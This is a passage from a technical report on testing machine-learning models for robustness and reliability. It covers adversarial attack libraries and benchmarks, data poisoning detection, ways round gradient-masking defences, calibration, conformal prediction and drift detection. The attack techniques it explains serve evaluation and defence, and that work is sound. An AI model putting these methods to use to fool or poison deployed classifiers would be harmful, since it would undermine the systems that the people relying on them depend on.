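Some of ART's tests concern poisoning attacks, which target the training data rather than the model's input in use. An attacker might plant examples that make the finished model classify a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on ordinary test data stays high because those signs have no sticker. To look for planted examples, ART can run the training data through the network, record the activity of the last hidden layer, and split the records for each class into two clusters. The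 poisoned examples tend to gather in one of them. Because the method returns two clusters even from clean data, ART then compares their sizes and spacing, and an analyst can inspect the images. Nicolae and colleagues show a class of handwritten fives in which one cluster contained fours with a small dot in the corner.

Other modules test whether an outsider can copy the model by querying it or recover facts about the people in its training data. One of the privacy measures on ART's *art.metrics* page compares the outputs of models trained with and without a particular person's record. A large difference suggests that the model reveals something about that person. A model can do well on this measure and badly on robust accuracy, so saying that a company "tested its model with ART" does not specify which threat it tested.

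### ART and current models

ART has kept up with image models better than with language models. Version 1.16.0 added support for models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing trained models, and for smoothed versions of vision transformers, according to the release notes reproduced on NewReleases. Version 1.20.0 added recent versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and a score that measures robustness using generative models. The same notes show that ART dropped support for two ageing software frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, which its documentation still lists as supported. VentureBeat's *When is ART useful when it's IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for AI* reported that the developers were also working on models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text.

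The documentation lists no module specifically for chatbots. The methods in this section don't transfer easily to chatbots, because a word can't change by 0.01 and a free-form answer is rarely just right or wrong. A tester can still use ART on a classifier that a chatbot company has built from a language model, but not to measure whether the chatbot gives harmful answers. IBM has a separate framework, ARES, for broader tests of AI systems. IBM Research's *ARES documentation* describes it as a tool for automated red-teaming, or simulated attacks.

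Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in ART versions up to 1.20.1. The flaw is in the component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. When that component loads a model file for a robustness test, code hidden in the file can run on the tester's computer. An assessor who uses the component to test an outside company's model should do so on an isolated machine.

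## Why two tools can give different robustness figures

A robust accuracy figure depends on the attack as well as the model. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test one model on 50 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The model classifies 58 percent of the pictures correctly after Foolbox's projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. After two versions of Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, it classifies 52 percent correctly, which is three fewer pictures.

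A weak or badly configured attack can miss adversarial examples but can't produce false ones, so its errors always overstate the model's robustness and can make a fragile model look safe.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared attacks by running them on the same set of models. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, AdvLib, Torchattacks and DeepRobust) and from code by the attacks' inventors. They used five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset. With few exceptions, they used the attacks' default settings.

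Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward passes, which give a prediction, and backward passes, which give a gradient. After that, the software returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could keep running but not improve. The software also saved each run's best result, because some libraries return the last attempt even if an earlier one was better.

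For fixed-budget attacks, the software tried ten budgets in turn. It doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until it had a range, which it then narrowed.

To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest successful change that any of them had found for each image. Together these changes stand in for an ideal attack. An attack's optimality on one model is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

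where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy before any attack and $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero. $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of robust accuracy for the actual attack and the ideal one, measured up to $\epsilon_0$. The overall score is the average over all the models for a dataset.

The smallest changes for the ten inputs in the previous section ranged from 0 to 0.12 and averaged 0.045. Accuracy before the attack was 90 percent, so $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is 0.108. If an attack always needs twice the smallest change, $A$ is 0.070 and the attack scores 0.038/0.063, or 60 percent. A tester who used this attack with a budget of 0.05 would report robust accuracy of 60 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent.

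A score of 100 percent means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better, because nobody knows the true minimum for these networks.

### Defaults, loss functions and bugs

The same attack often scored very differently across libraries. The table gives some of the larger gaps. FMN and BIM are two other gradient-based attacks.

| Attack and norm | Dataset | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation |
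|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, $\ell_1$ | CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| APGD, maximum norm | CIFAR-10 | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| BIM, Euclidean | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.6% |
| FMN, Euclidean | CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| APGD, Euclidean | ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| APGD, maximum norm | ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

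Cinà and colleagues trace ART's low score in the first row to a default setting. ART's APGD starts from five random points, while the original starts from one. The test allows 2,000 passes across ten trial budgets, or about 200 each. An attack that runs five times per trial can use all 2,000 in two trials, before it reaches the small budgets needed for a good score. Without a cap on passes, extra restarts normally make an attack more thorough, so the low score doesn't show that ART's APGD would give a misleading figure to a tester who ran it to completion at a single budget.

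Restarts may not explain the whole gap. ART has the same restart default in the maximum norm, where it trails by only 20 points. Another possible reason is that the original code in the first row is a variant of APGD designed for the $\ell_1$ norm, while ART's is the general attack. The gap was largest on an adversarially trained model (one trained on attacked images), where the original scored 97 percent and ART 3 percent.

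The original code is no gold standard either, as its ImageNet scores in the Euclidean and maximum norms show. There the likely cause is the loss function. The original used cross-entropy, the loss $-\ln p_y$ from the previous section, which becomes almost flat when the model is very confident. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

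Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes the model look far more confident without changing any prediction. This scaling can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but it leaves the DLR unchanged.

Cinà and colleagues also count five programming errors and describe three, which cause crashes under certain conditions in the original code for one attack, in a Torchattacks version of DeepFool and in a Foolbox version of FMN. The benchmark's detailed tables show a worse failure, which a tester could miss more easily than a crash. Torchattacks' APGD was among the best attacks in the maximum norm when it processed one image at a time, but in larger batches it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never took a step. Its reported success rate against the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2 percent, which is the share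 of images the model already got wrong. A tester who trusted that result would report a robust accuracy of about 95 percent for a model that RobustBench lists at zero with a budget of 8/255. It is unclear whether the fault lay in the library or in how it interacted with the benchmark.

Similar problems had appeared five years earlier in DeepSec, a platform that reimplemented many attacks and defences behind a single interface. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, checked four of its attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each. DeepSec's version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) succeeded 30.4 percent of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 66 percent for Carlini's version on the same model. Another attack's success rate rose from 76 to 95 percent when Carlini used the CleverHans version. Success rates also varied between runs, with a standard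 deviation of 6.8 percentage points over sixteen runs of DeepSec's FGSM, but DeepSec's developers reported no margins of error.

DeepSec's developers also generated attacks against an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, which tests only whether attacks transfer. They then averaged the results of different attacks. If one attack always succeeds and nine always fail, the model scores 90 percent for robustness, even though an attacker could defeat it every time by using the one that works.

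Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, connect these problems to the AI Act's robustness requirements and warn that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool. They advise auditing an attack's code before relying on it, much as some safety-critical industries require for verification tools, a process called tool qualification. Such details are easy to get wrong. The paper itself credits the 90.9 percent score to AdvLib, but the AttackBench tables list that score for the original code and about 81 percent for AdvLib.

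### Defences that only hide the gradient

A correctly programmed attack can fail even when the model isn't robust. Suppose the bank from the previous section tries to protect its fraud model by rounding every feature to one decimal place. Tiny changes no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the input unchanged, and the model appears perfectly robust. But a fraudster can still work out which way to push each feature by ignoring the rounding. Changing all three by just over 0.05 turns (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.7, 0.3) after rounding, which scores 0.4 and escapes the flag. Without rounding, the fraudster needed a change of 0.075, so the defence has made this payment easier to disguise while preventing FGSM from detecting the weakness.

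Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds.

| Kind | What hides the gradient | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step without a usable slope, such as rounding | Replace the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
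| Vanishing or exploding | A long loop of repeated calculations | Rewrite the search so that the gradient doesn't pass through the loop |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing accuracy to zero for four of them. Adversarial training held up much better, keeping 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

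Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, all of which a tester can check with an ordinary toolbox:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100 percent of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

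Each sign suggests that the attack's search is stuck, because of either the defence or a bug. Carlini found the last sign in DeepSec, where attacks allowed a change of up to 0.6 succeeded less often than those limited to 0.2. In AttackBench, one Foolbox maximum-norm attack succeeded on only 43 percent of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the size of the change. Passing all five checks is reassuring but doesn't rule out hidden gradients.

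One of the AttackBench models has a defence that obfuscates gradients, which hinders some attacks far more than others. The original code for the FAB attack scored 97 percent on the undefended CIFAR-10 model in the Euclidean norm, but 1.4 percent on the model with obfuscated gradients. The original APGD fell only from 98 to 93 percent. A tester who had only FAB would have overestimated the second model's robustness.

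The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence were expected to try one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a problem for toolboxes, which consist of ready-made attacks. The conclusion may not last, as *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now tests language models on breaking published defences.

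### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, released in 2020, is meant to be a fixed test that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: APGD with cross-entropy, a targeted APGD with the DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, which uses queries instead of gradients. Together they are noticeably stronger than PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one model's robust accuracy was 51.31 percent under PGD and 42.43 percent under AutoAttack at the same budget.

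RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Its entry rules exclude models that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop to make a prediction. These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues argue that, with such restrictions, a fixed test is mostly accurate without adaptive attacks, which take a lot of time and can't be standardised. They still publish results from stronger attacks when someone supplies them.

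The leaderboard offers some support for this view. In April 2026, its main CIFAR-10 list, for a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, had 99 entries. For 95 of them, the AutoAttack figure was within one percentage point of the lowest known robust accuracy. But for many models nobody may have tried a stronger attack, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The four exceptions all contain unusual components. One of them, MeanSparse, would rank first with 75.28 percent under AutoAttack alone, but an attack adapted to it lowers the figure to 73.10 percent, which puts it second. The same happens at the top of the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Another CIFAR-10 model falls from 71.28 to 64.20 percent.

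Researchers still use the leaderboard as the reference, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) did so in September. But the leaderboard seems to have stalled. The leading CIFAR-10 model, at 73.71 percent, dates from 2024, and no entry is newer. When Ecosyste.ms checked AutoAttack's code in September 2025, it had not changed since May 2024. Keeping the test unchanged makes old and new results comparable, but also gives developers time to build models that happen to resist those four attacks. RobustBench invites outside evaluations partly to guard against this.

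Critics disagree about what is wrong with the test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that it is unrealistically strong, because at 8/255 simple software can detect nearly all the altered images. This matters if the deployed system includes a detector, although an attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it. The paper also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD instead, partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly all ordinary models to below 10 percent accuracy and so couldn't separate them. That seems a better reason to lower the budget than to choose a weaker attack.

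Others object to what the leaderboard compares. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), the entries differ so much in design, training budget and use of synthetic images that a reader can't tell which training methods are responsible for the robustness. This matters less to an assessor, who needs to know only how robust the finished model is. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the leaderboard for lacking undefended models for comparison, which hides how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy. The main CIFAR-10 list has only one, in last place. Testing under a single norm can also hide weaknesses. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

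Even two results labelled "AutoAttack" may come from different tests. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and used fewer steps, which gave figures about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is larger than the 0.38 points between fourth and fifth place on the main CIFAR-10 list.

### What a report has to state

The Foolbox test at the start of this section is almost reproducible. Croce and colleagues give the model, attack, norm, budget and images, but their instructions install whichever version of Foolbox is current and leave PGD's other settings at their defaults. Someone who follows them after an update could get a different figure without knowing why. A complete report needs all of the following:

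| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Library and version | ART 1.18.0 changed how PGD scales gradients in some norms |
| Attack | PGD and APGD gave 58 and 52 percent for the same model |
| Parameters | Steps, restarts, loss function, batch size and random seed can all change the result |
| Norm and perturbation budget | A model can rank higher in one norm and lower in another |
| Data | Different test images give different figures |

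A report should list the attack's parameter values rather than just say "default settings". Torchattacks runs APGD for ten steps from one starting point by default, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. A report should also say whether the tester limited the number of passes through the model, because that limit put ART at a disadvantage in AttackBench for using restarts.

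The choice of test data can affect a robustness figure more than the choice of attack. The model that scored 52 percent on 50 pictures has a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent on the leaderboard, even though the leaderboard uses all four parts of AutoAttack and the small test used only two versions of APGD. With 50 pictures, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two tools.

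## Reliability: uncertainty, calibration and changing data

Even without an adversarial attack, a model that did well in testing can start to make mistakes when a camera lens gets dirty or a recession changes who applies for loans. Reliability is the degree to which a model keeps working under such conditions and gives lower confidence scores when it doesn't.

Fog can change a photograph by far more than the usual attack budget of 8/255, but its changes are not chosen to fool the model. Robust accuracy and performance in fog are therefore poor guides to each other.

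### Noise and lack of data

*A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (Pintz, Sicking and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, two loan applicants may fill in identical forms, but only one repays. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the best model, often because there are too few examples. A bank that has never lent to anyone over 80 has little basis for predicting whether a 90-year-old will repay.

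More records reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty, which can be reduced only by changing the features. A bank that also asked about job security, for example, might be able to tell the two applicants apart. Ghosh and colleagues, who introduced IBM's UQ360, therefore suggest improving how the data represent the world when data uncertainty is high, and collecting more data when model uncertainty is high.

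UQ360 can separate the two if it has class probabilities from several models. The calculation uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. For $M$ models with average prediction $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

The first term on the right estimates the noise, and the remainder estimates the uncertainty from lack of data. If two models both give an applicant a 50 percent chance of repaying, the total is 0.69 and all of it is noise. If one gives 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the average and the total are unchanged, but 0.37 of the total now comes from disagreement between the models. The method fails when the models have the same gap in their training data. If none of them was trained on applicants over 80, they may agree about a 90-year-old and all be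 wrong.

### Prediction intervals in UQ360

For a model that predicts a number, such as a house's sale price, UQ360 can give a range instead of a single figure. Ghosh and colleagues call a method intrinsic if the model produces the uncertainty estimate along with its prediction, and extrinsic if a separate step adds the estimate to an existing model.

| Method in UQ360 | Where the uncertainty comes from | Works on a model already trained |
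|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | The model predicts chosen percentiles | No |
| Bayesian neural network | The model learns a range of plausible values for each weight | No |
| Gaussian process | Uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training examples | No |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | The software estimates how the weights would change if the training data changed slightly | Yes |
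| Meta-model | A second model learns to predict the first one's errors | Yes |

Quantile regression is the easiest to follow. To predict the percentile $\tau$ of the price $y$, training minimises

$$L_\tau(y, q) = \max\bigl(\tau (y - q),\; (\tau - 1)(y - q)\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the prediction. With $\tau = 0.95$, a prediction that is €1,000 too low costs 19 times as much as one that is €1,000 too high, so the model settles on a figure that about 95 percent of prices fall below. A second model with $\tau = 0.05$ supplies the lower end of a 90 percent interval.

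UQ360 scores intervals by their coverage and their width. If the interval for case $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) and the mean prediction interval width (MPIW) are

$$\text{PICP} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[l_i \le y_i \le u_i], \qquad \text{MPIW} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (u_i - l_i)$$

Coverage and width each mean little alone. An interval from zero to a billion euros would cover every house price but be useless. Yet the model-selection example on IBM's *UQ360* page picks the settings with the highest coverage and ignores width, which can favour intervals that are wider than necessary.

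Some scores combine coverage and width. One is the Winkler score, which scikit-learn-contrib, a collection of community projects built around the scikit-learn library, defines as the average of each interval's width plus a penalty for misses. The penalty is $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the interval misses, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model's 90 percent intervals are €80,000 wide and cover 90 houses in 100, while another's are €50,000 wide and cover only 75. If the misses average €15,000, the first model scores better, with 110,000 against 125,000. If they average €5,000, the second scores better, with 75,000 against 90,000, although it misses two and a half times as often as it should. A report should therefore give coverage and width separately, even if it also gives a combined score.

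UQ360 can also compare models across a range of interval widths. It widens and narrows all of a model's intervals together and plots how the misses change. The function described in IBM's *Regression Metrics* compares the area under this curve with the area under the curve for a band of constant width, which shows whether the model makes its intervals wider for the cases that need it.

### Calibration error

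A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of its predictions at 80 percent confidence are correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

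$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 too confident |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 not confident enough |

The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. If the software puts all 100 predictions in one bin, average confidence is 78 percent and accuracy is 74 percent, so the ECE falls to 0.04. The model hasn't changed, but its overconfident and underconfident predictions now partly cancel out.

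Using too many bins can have the opposite effect and make a well-calibrated model look bad, because a small test set leaves few predictions in each bin. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 80 percent confidence, the chance that exactly eight are right is less than a third, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.10. Researchers often use 15 bins, but some give each bin the same range of confidence and others give each the same number of predictions. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the binning method, the number of bins and the number of test cases.

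A perfect ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence figures. In the example, a model that stated 74 percent confidence for every prediction would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could tell its better predictions from its worse ones. The Brier score, which UQ360 also offers, takes this into account. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

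| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.08 | 0.194 |
| 74% and 74% | 0 | 0.192 |
| 80% and 65% | 0 | 0.187 |

The last row has the lowest Brier score because its confidence is both accurate and informative. The Brier score needs no bins, but its definition also varies. With several classes, some researchers sum the squared errors across classes and others average them, so with ten classes the sum is ten times the average.

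Developers can often correct a miscalibrated model without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$ before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks the $T$ that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples. In Captum's toy network, whose scores were −4.4 and 10.9, a temperature of 10 would lower the confidence from above 99.9999 percent to 82 percent without changing the prediction. UQ360 includes Platt scaling, which is similar but also adds a constant, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the results.

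### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees that a 90 percent interval will cover 90 percent of new cases. Conformal prediction does, for any model, under one assumption. In its common "split" form it works like this:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, calculate the error $s_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$, where $f$ is the model.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $q$.
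4. For a new case $x$, report the interval from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$.

With 99 past house sales and $\alpha = 0.1$, the software takes the 90th smallest error. If that is €42,000, a house valued at €300,000 gets an interval from €258,000 to €342,000. The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(f(X) - q \le Y \le f(X) + q\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the new house comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor, although the intervals will then be wide.

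The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. This holds for random draws from one population and fails if house prices crash after the bank collects its 99 sales. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over possible sets of past sales and over houses. With only 99 sales, the true coverage typically varies by about three percentage points from one set to another. Coverage can also vary between types of houses. Intervals that cover 846 of 900 ordinary houses and only 54 of 100 unusual ones still cover 90 percent overall.

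For a classifier, the result is a set of classes instead of an interval. The software can use one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class as the error. If $q$ is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2, so a clear photograph might get "cat" and a blurred one might get "cat or dog".

The paper that introduced UQ360 doesn't list conformal prediction, but several other libraries offer it, including crepes, Puncc, MAPIE and TorchCP. MAPIE, from scikit-learn-contrib, works with scikit-learn models, and TorchCP works with PyTorch. The calibrated-explanations library uses related methods to quantify the uncertainty of feature attributions, and it also has a guide to the AI Act.

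### Detecting that the data have changed

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, undermines both conformal guarantees and ordinary test results. Cobb explains in *Protecting Your Machine Learning Against Drift* that performance on held-out data predicts future performance only if the process behind the data stays the same. Seldon, the maker of Alibi, has a second library called Alibi Detect that checks for such changes. It compares recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from the training data, and doesn't need correct answers for the new cases.

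The table in Seldon's *Alibi Detect* lists 13 drift detectors, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test for numerical features and the chi-squared test for categories. The K-S test works on one feature at a time. It finds the share of values at or below each point in the two samples, $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$, and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr|$$

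Suppose 50 percent of past applicants and 70 percent of recent ones earn less than €40,000, and no other income threshold gives a larger gap. Then $D$ is 0.20. With 100 applicants in each sample, that is barely enough to count as drift at the usual 5 percent significance level, and with 50 in each it is not enough. With 10,000 in each, a gap of 0.02 would count as drift, even though it may not affect the model's accuracy.

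Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. If a bank runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. DataEval, a separate library with a similar detector, offers two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25 percent. The false discovery rate correction is less strict and limits the expected fraction of alarms that are false.

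Separate tests also miss changes in how features go together. If high earners used to have small debts and now have large ones, while low earners changed the other way, the income and debt figures may each look the same as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole cases:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

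Here $x$ and $x'$ are reference cases, $y$ and $y'$ are new ones, and $k$ measures how similar two cases are. The result is near zero when reference and new cases resemble each other as much as they resemble others in their own group. To decide whether a value is unusually large, the software shuffles the reference and new cases together many times and recalculates the value each time. For images and text, where comparing raw pixels or words works poorly, Seldon supplies preprocessing steps that convert each input to a shorter list of numbers, for instance from a hidden layer of the model.

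An alarm means only that the inputs have changed, and the model may still be accurate. The lack of an alarm is even weaker evidence about the model's accuracy. If interest rates rise and the same kinds of people start to default more often, their application forms will look the same as before, and only later repayment records can reveal the problem.

Alibi Detect is more actively maintained than Alibi. pepy.tech's *alibi-detect* dates version 0.13.0 to 11 December 2025, though nearly half of the recent downloads it records are of the older version 0.11.5. Alibi Detect has the same licence as Alibi, but the charge for production use matters more because drift detection mostly takes place in production.

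### Corruptions and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's toolbox

A developer who can't wait for the data to change can simulate it. Researchers commonly add noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to test photographs at five levels of severity and measure accuracy and calibration at each. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's Responsible AI Toolbox treats attacks and corruptions as versions of one problem. Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, write any alteration of an input as $g_\delta(x)$, where $\delta$ might be a list of pixel changes, the density of the fog or the tilt of the camera. A developer can then look for the worst alteration of each input separately or the worst single alteration for the whole dataset:

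$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta} L\bigl(f(g_\delta(x)), y\bigr)\Bigr] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(f(g_\delta(x)), y\bigr)\bigr]$$

If a model misreads one photograph only when the camera tilts left and another only when it tilts right, a search that can choose a different tilt for each photograph reduces accuracy to zero. A search that must apply the same tilt to both reduces it to 50 percent. The first search is a better model of an attacker, and the second is a better model of a badly mounted camera.

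The toolbox can also train a model on the altered data. It repeatedly finds harmful alterations and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. This prepares the model for the alterations the developer thought of, but is not guaranteed to help with others.

Soklaski and colleagues criticise existing robustness tools for having few or no tests of their own code. They check their own toolbox with property-based testing, in which software generates many random inputs and verifies that a rule holds for each, for example that an image is never altered by more than the allowed amount. Such checks might have caught some of the bugs that AttackBench found in other libraries. A companion library, hydra-zen, helps developers save the full configuration of each run with its results, which covers much of what a robustness report has to state. The toolbox works only with PyTorch because Soklaski and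 colleagues found that supporting several frameworks made code hard to build on.

Severity levels are a weak point of this kind of testing because certifiers want the operating conditions defined. "Fog, level 3" doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres, and the same level can mean different things in different datasets.

### How calibration decays

A model that becomes less accurate under shift would do less harm if its confidence fell as well. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether confidence does fall. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five levels to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a third dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, they replaced categories with random ones. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted datasets and, for photographs, the 75th percentile.

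| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Dropout here means switching off random units and averaging many predictions. Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, held up best on photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertising data, ensembles did no better than an uncorrected model by this measure, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues also tested the models on a mix of DNA from known bacteria and from kinds the models had never seen. Even for the best method,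 fewer than 65 percent of the predictions with at least 90 percent confidence were right.

These networks are old, and some newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three earlier ones. The recent models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate model. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs for the same task, the recent models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

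*Beyond Accuracy*, an August 2026 satellite-imagery study by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (unrelated to the 2025 robustness paper with the same short title), had less encouraging results. It tested 16 pretrained networks on four classification datasets with artificial clouds added. At the third of five severity levels, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent. ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.400 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.038 to 0.241 for the general-purpose networks. The networks' calibration ranking on clear images barely predicted their ranking under cloud.

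The two results are compatible. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a model that starts out underconfident moves towards good calibration, while one that starts out well calibrated, as the satellite networks did, becomes overconfident. The recent models improve partly by luck, because two errors happen to cancel. This is also why correcting a model beforehand can make its calibration under shift worse. For EVA, another of the recent models, temperature scaling left the ECE 0.034 higher than no correction at the most severe level of corruption, because it had removed the underconfidence that would have offset the shift.

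Temperature scaling did not reduce the satellite networks' calibration error (ECE) under cloud, which rose from 0.400 to 0.403 in one group and from 0.241 to 0.251 in the other. The software had set the temperature using clear images, where the networks needed little correction. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

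Better remedies exist, at least for milder and more realistic changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from a different region. Ensembles again helped, as did starting from a large pretrained model instead of from scratch. For a single model, the most effective step was adding unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary examples, when fitting the temperature. This often worsened calibration on unshifted data and tended to harm ensembles. Methods designed for shift were not reliably better than simple ones. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes another such method and reports lower calibration error on simulated shifts.

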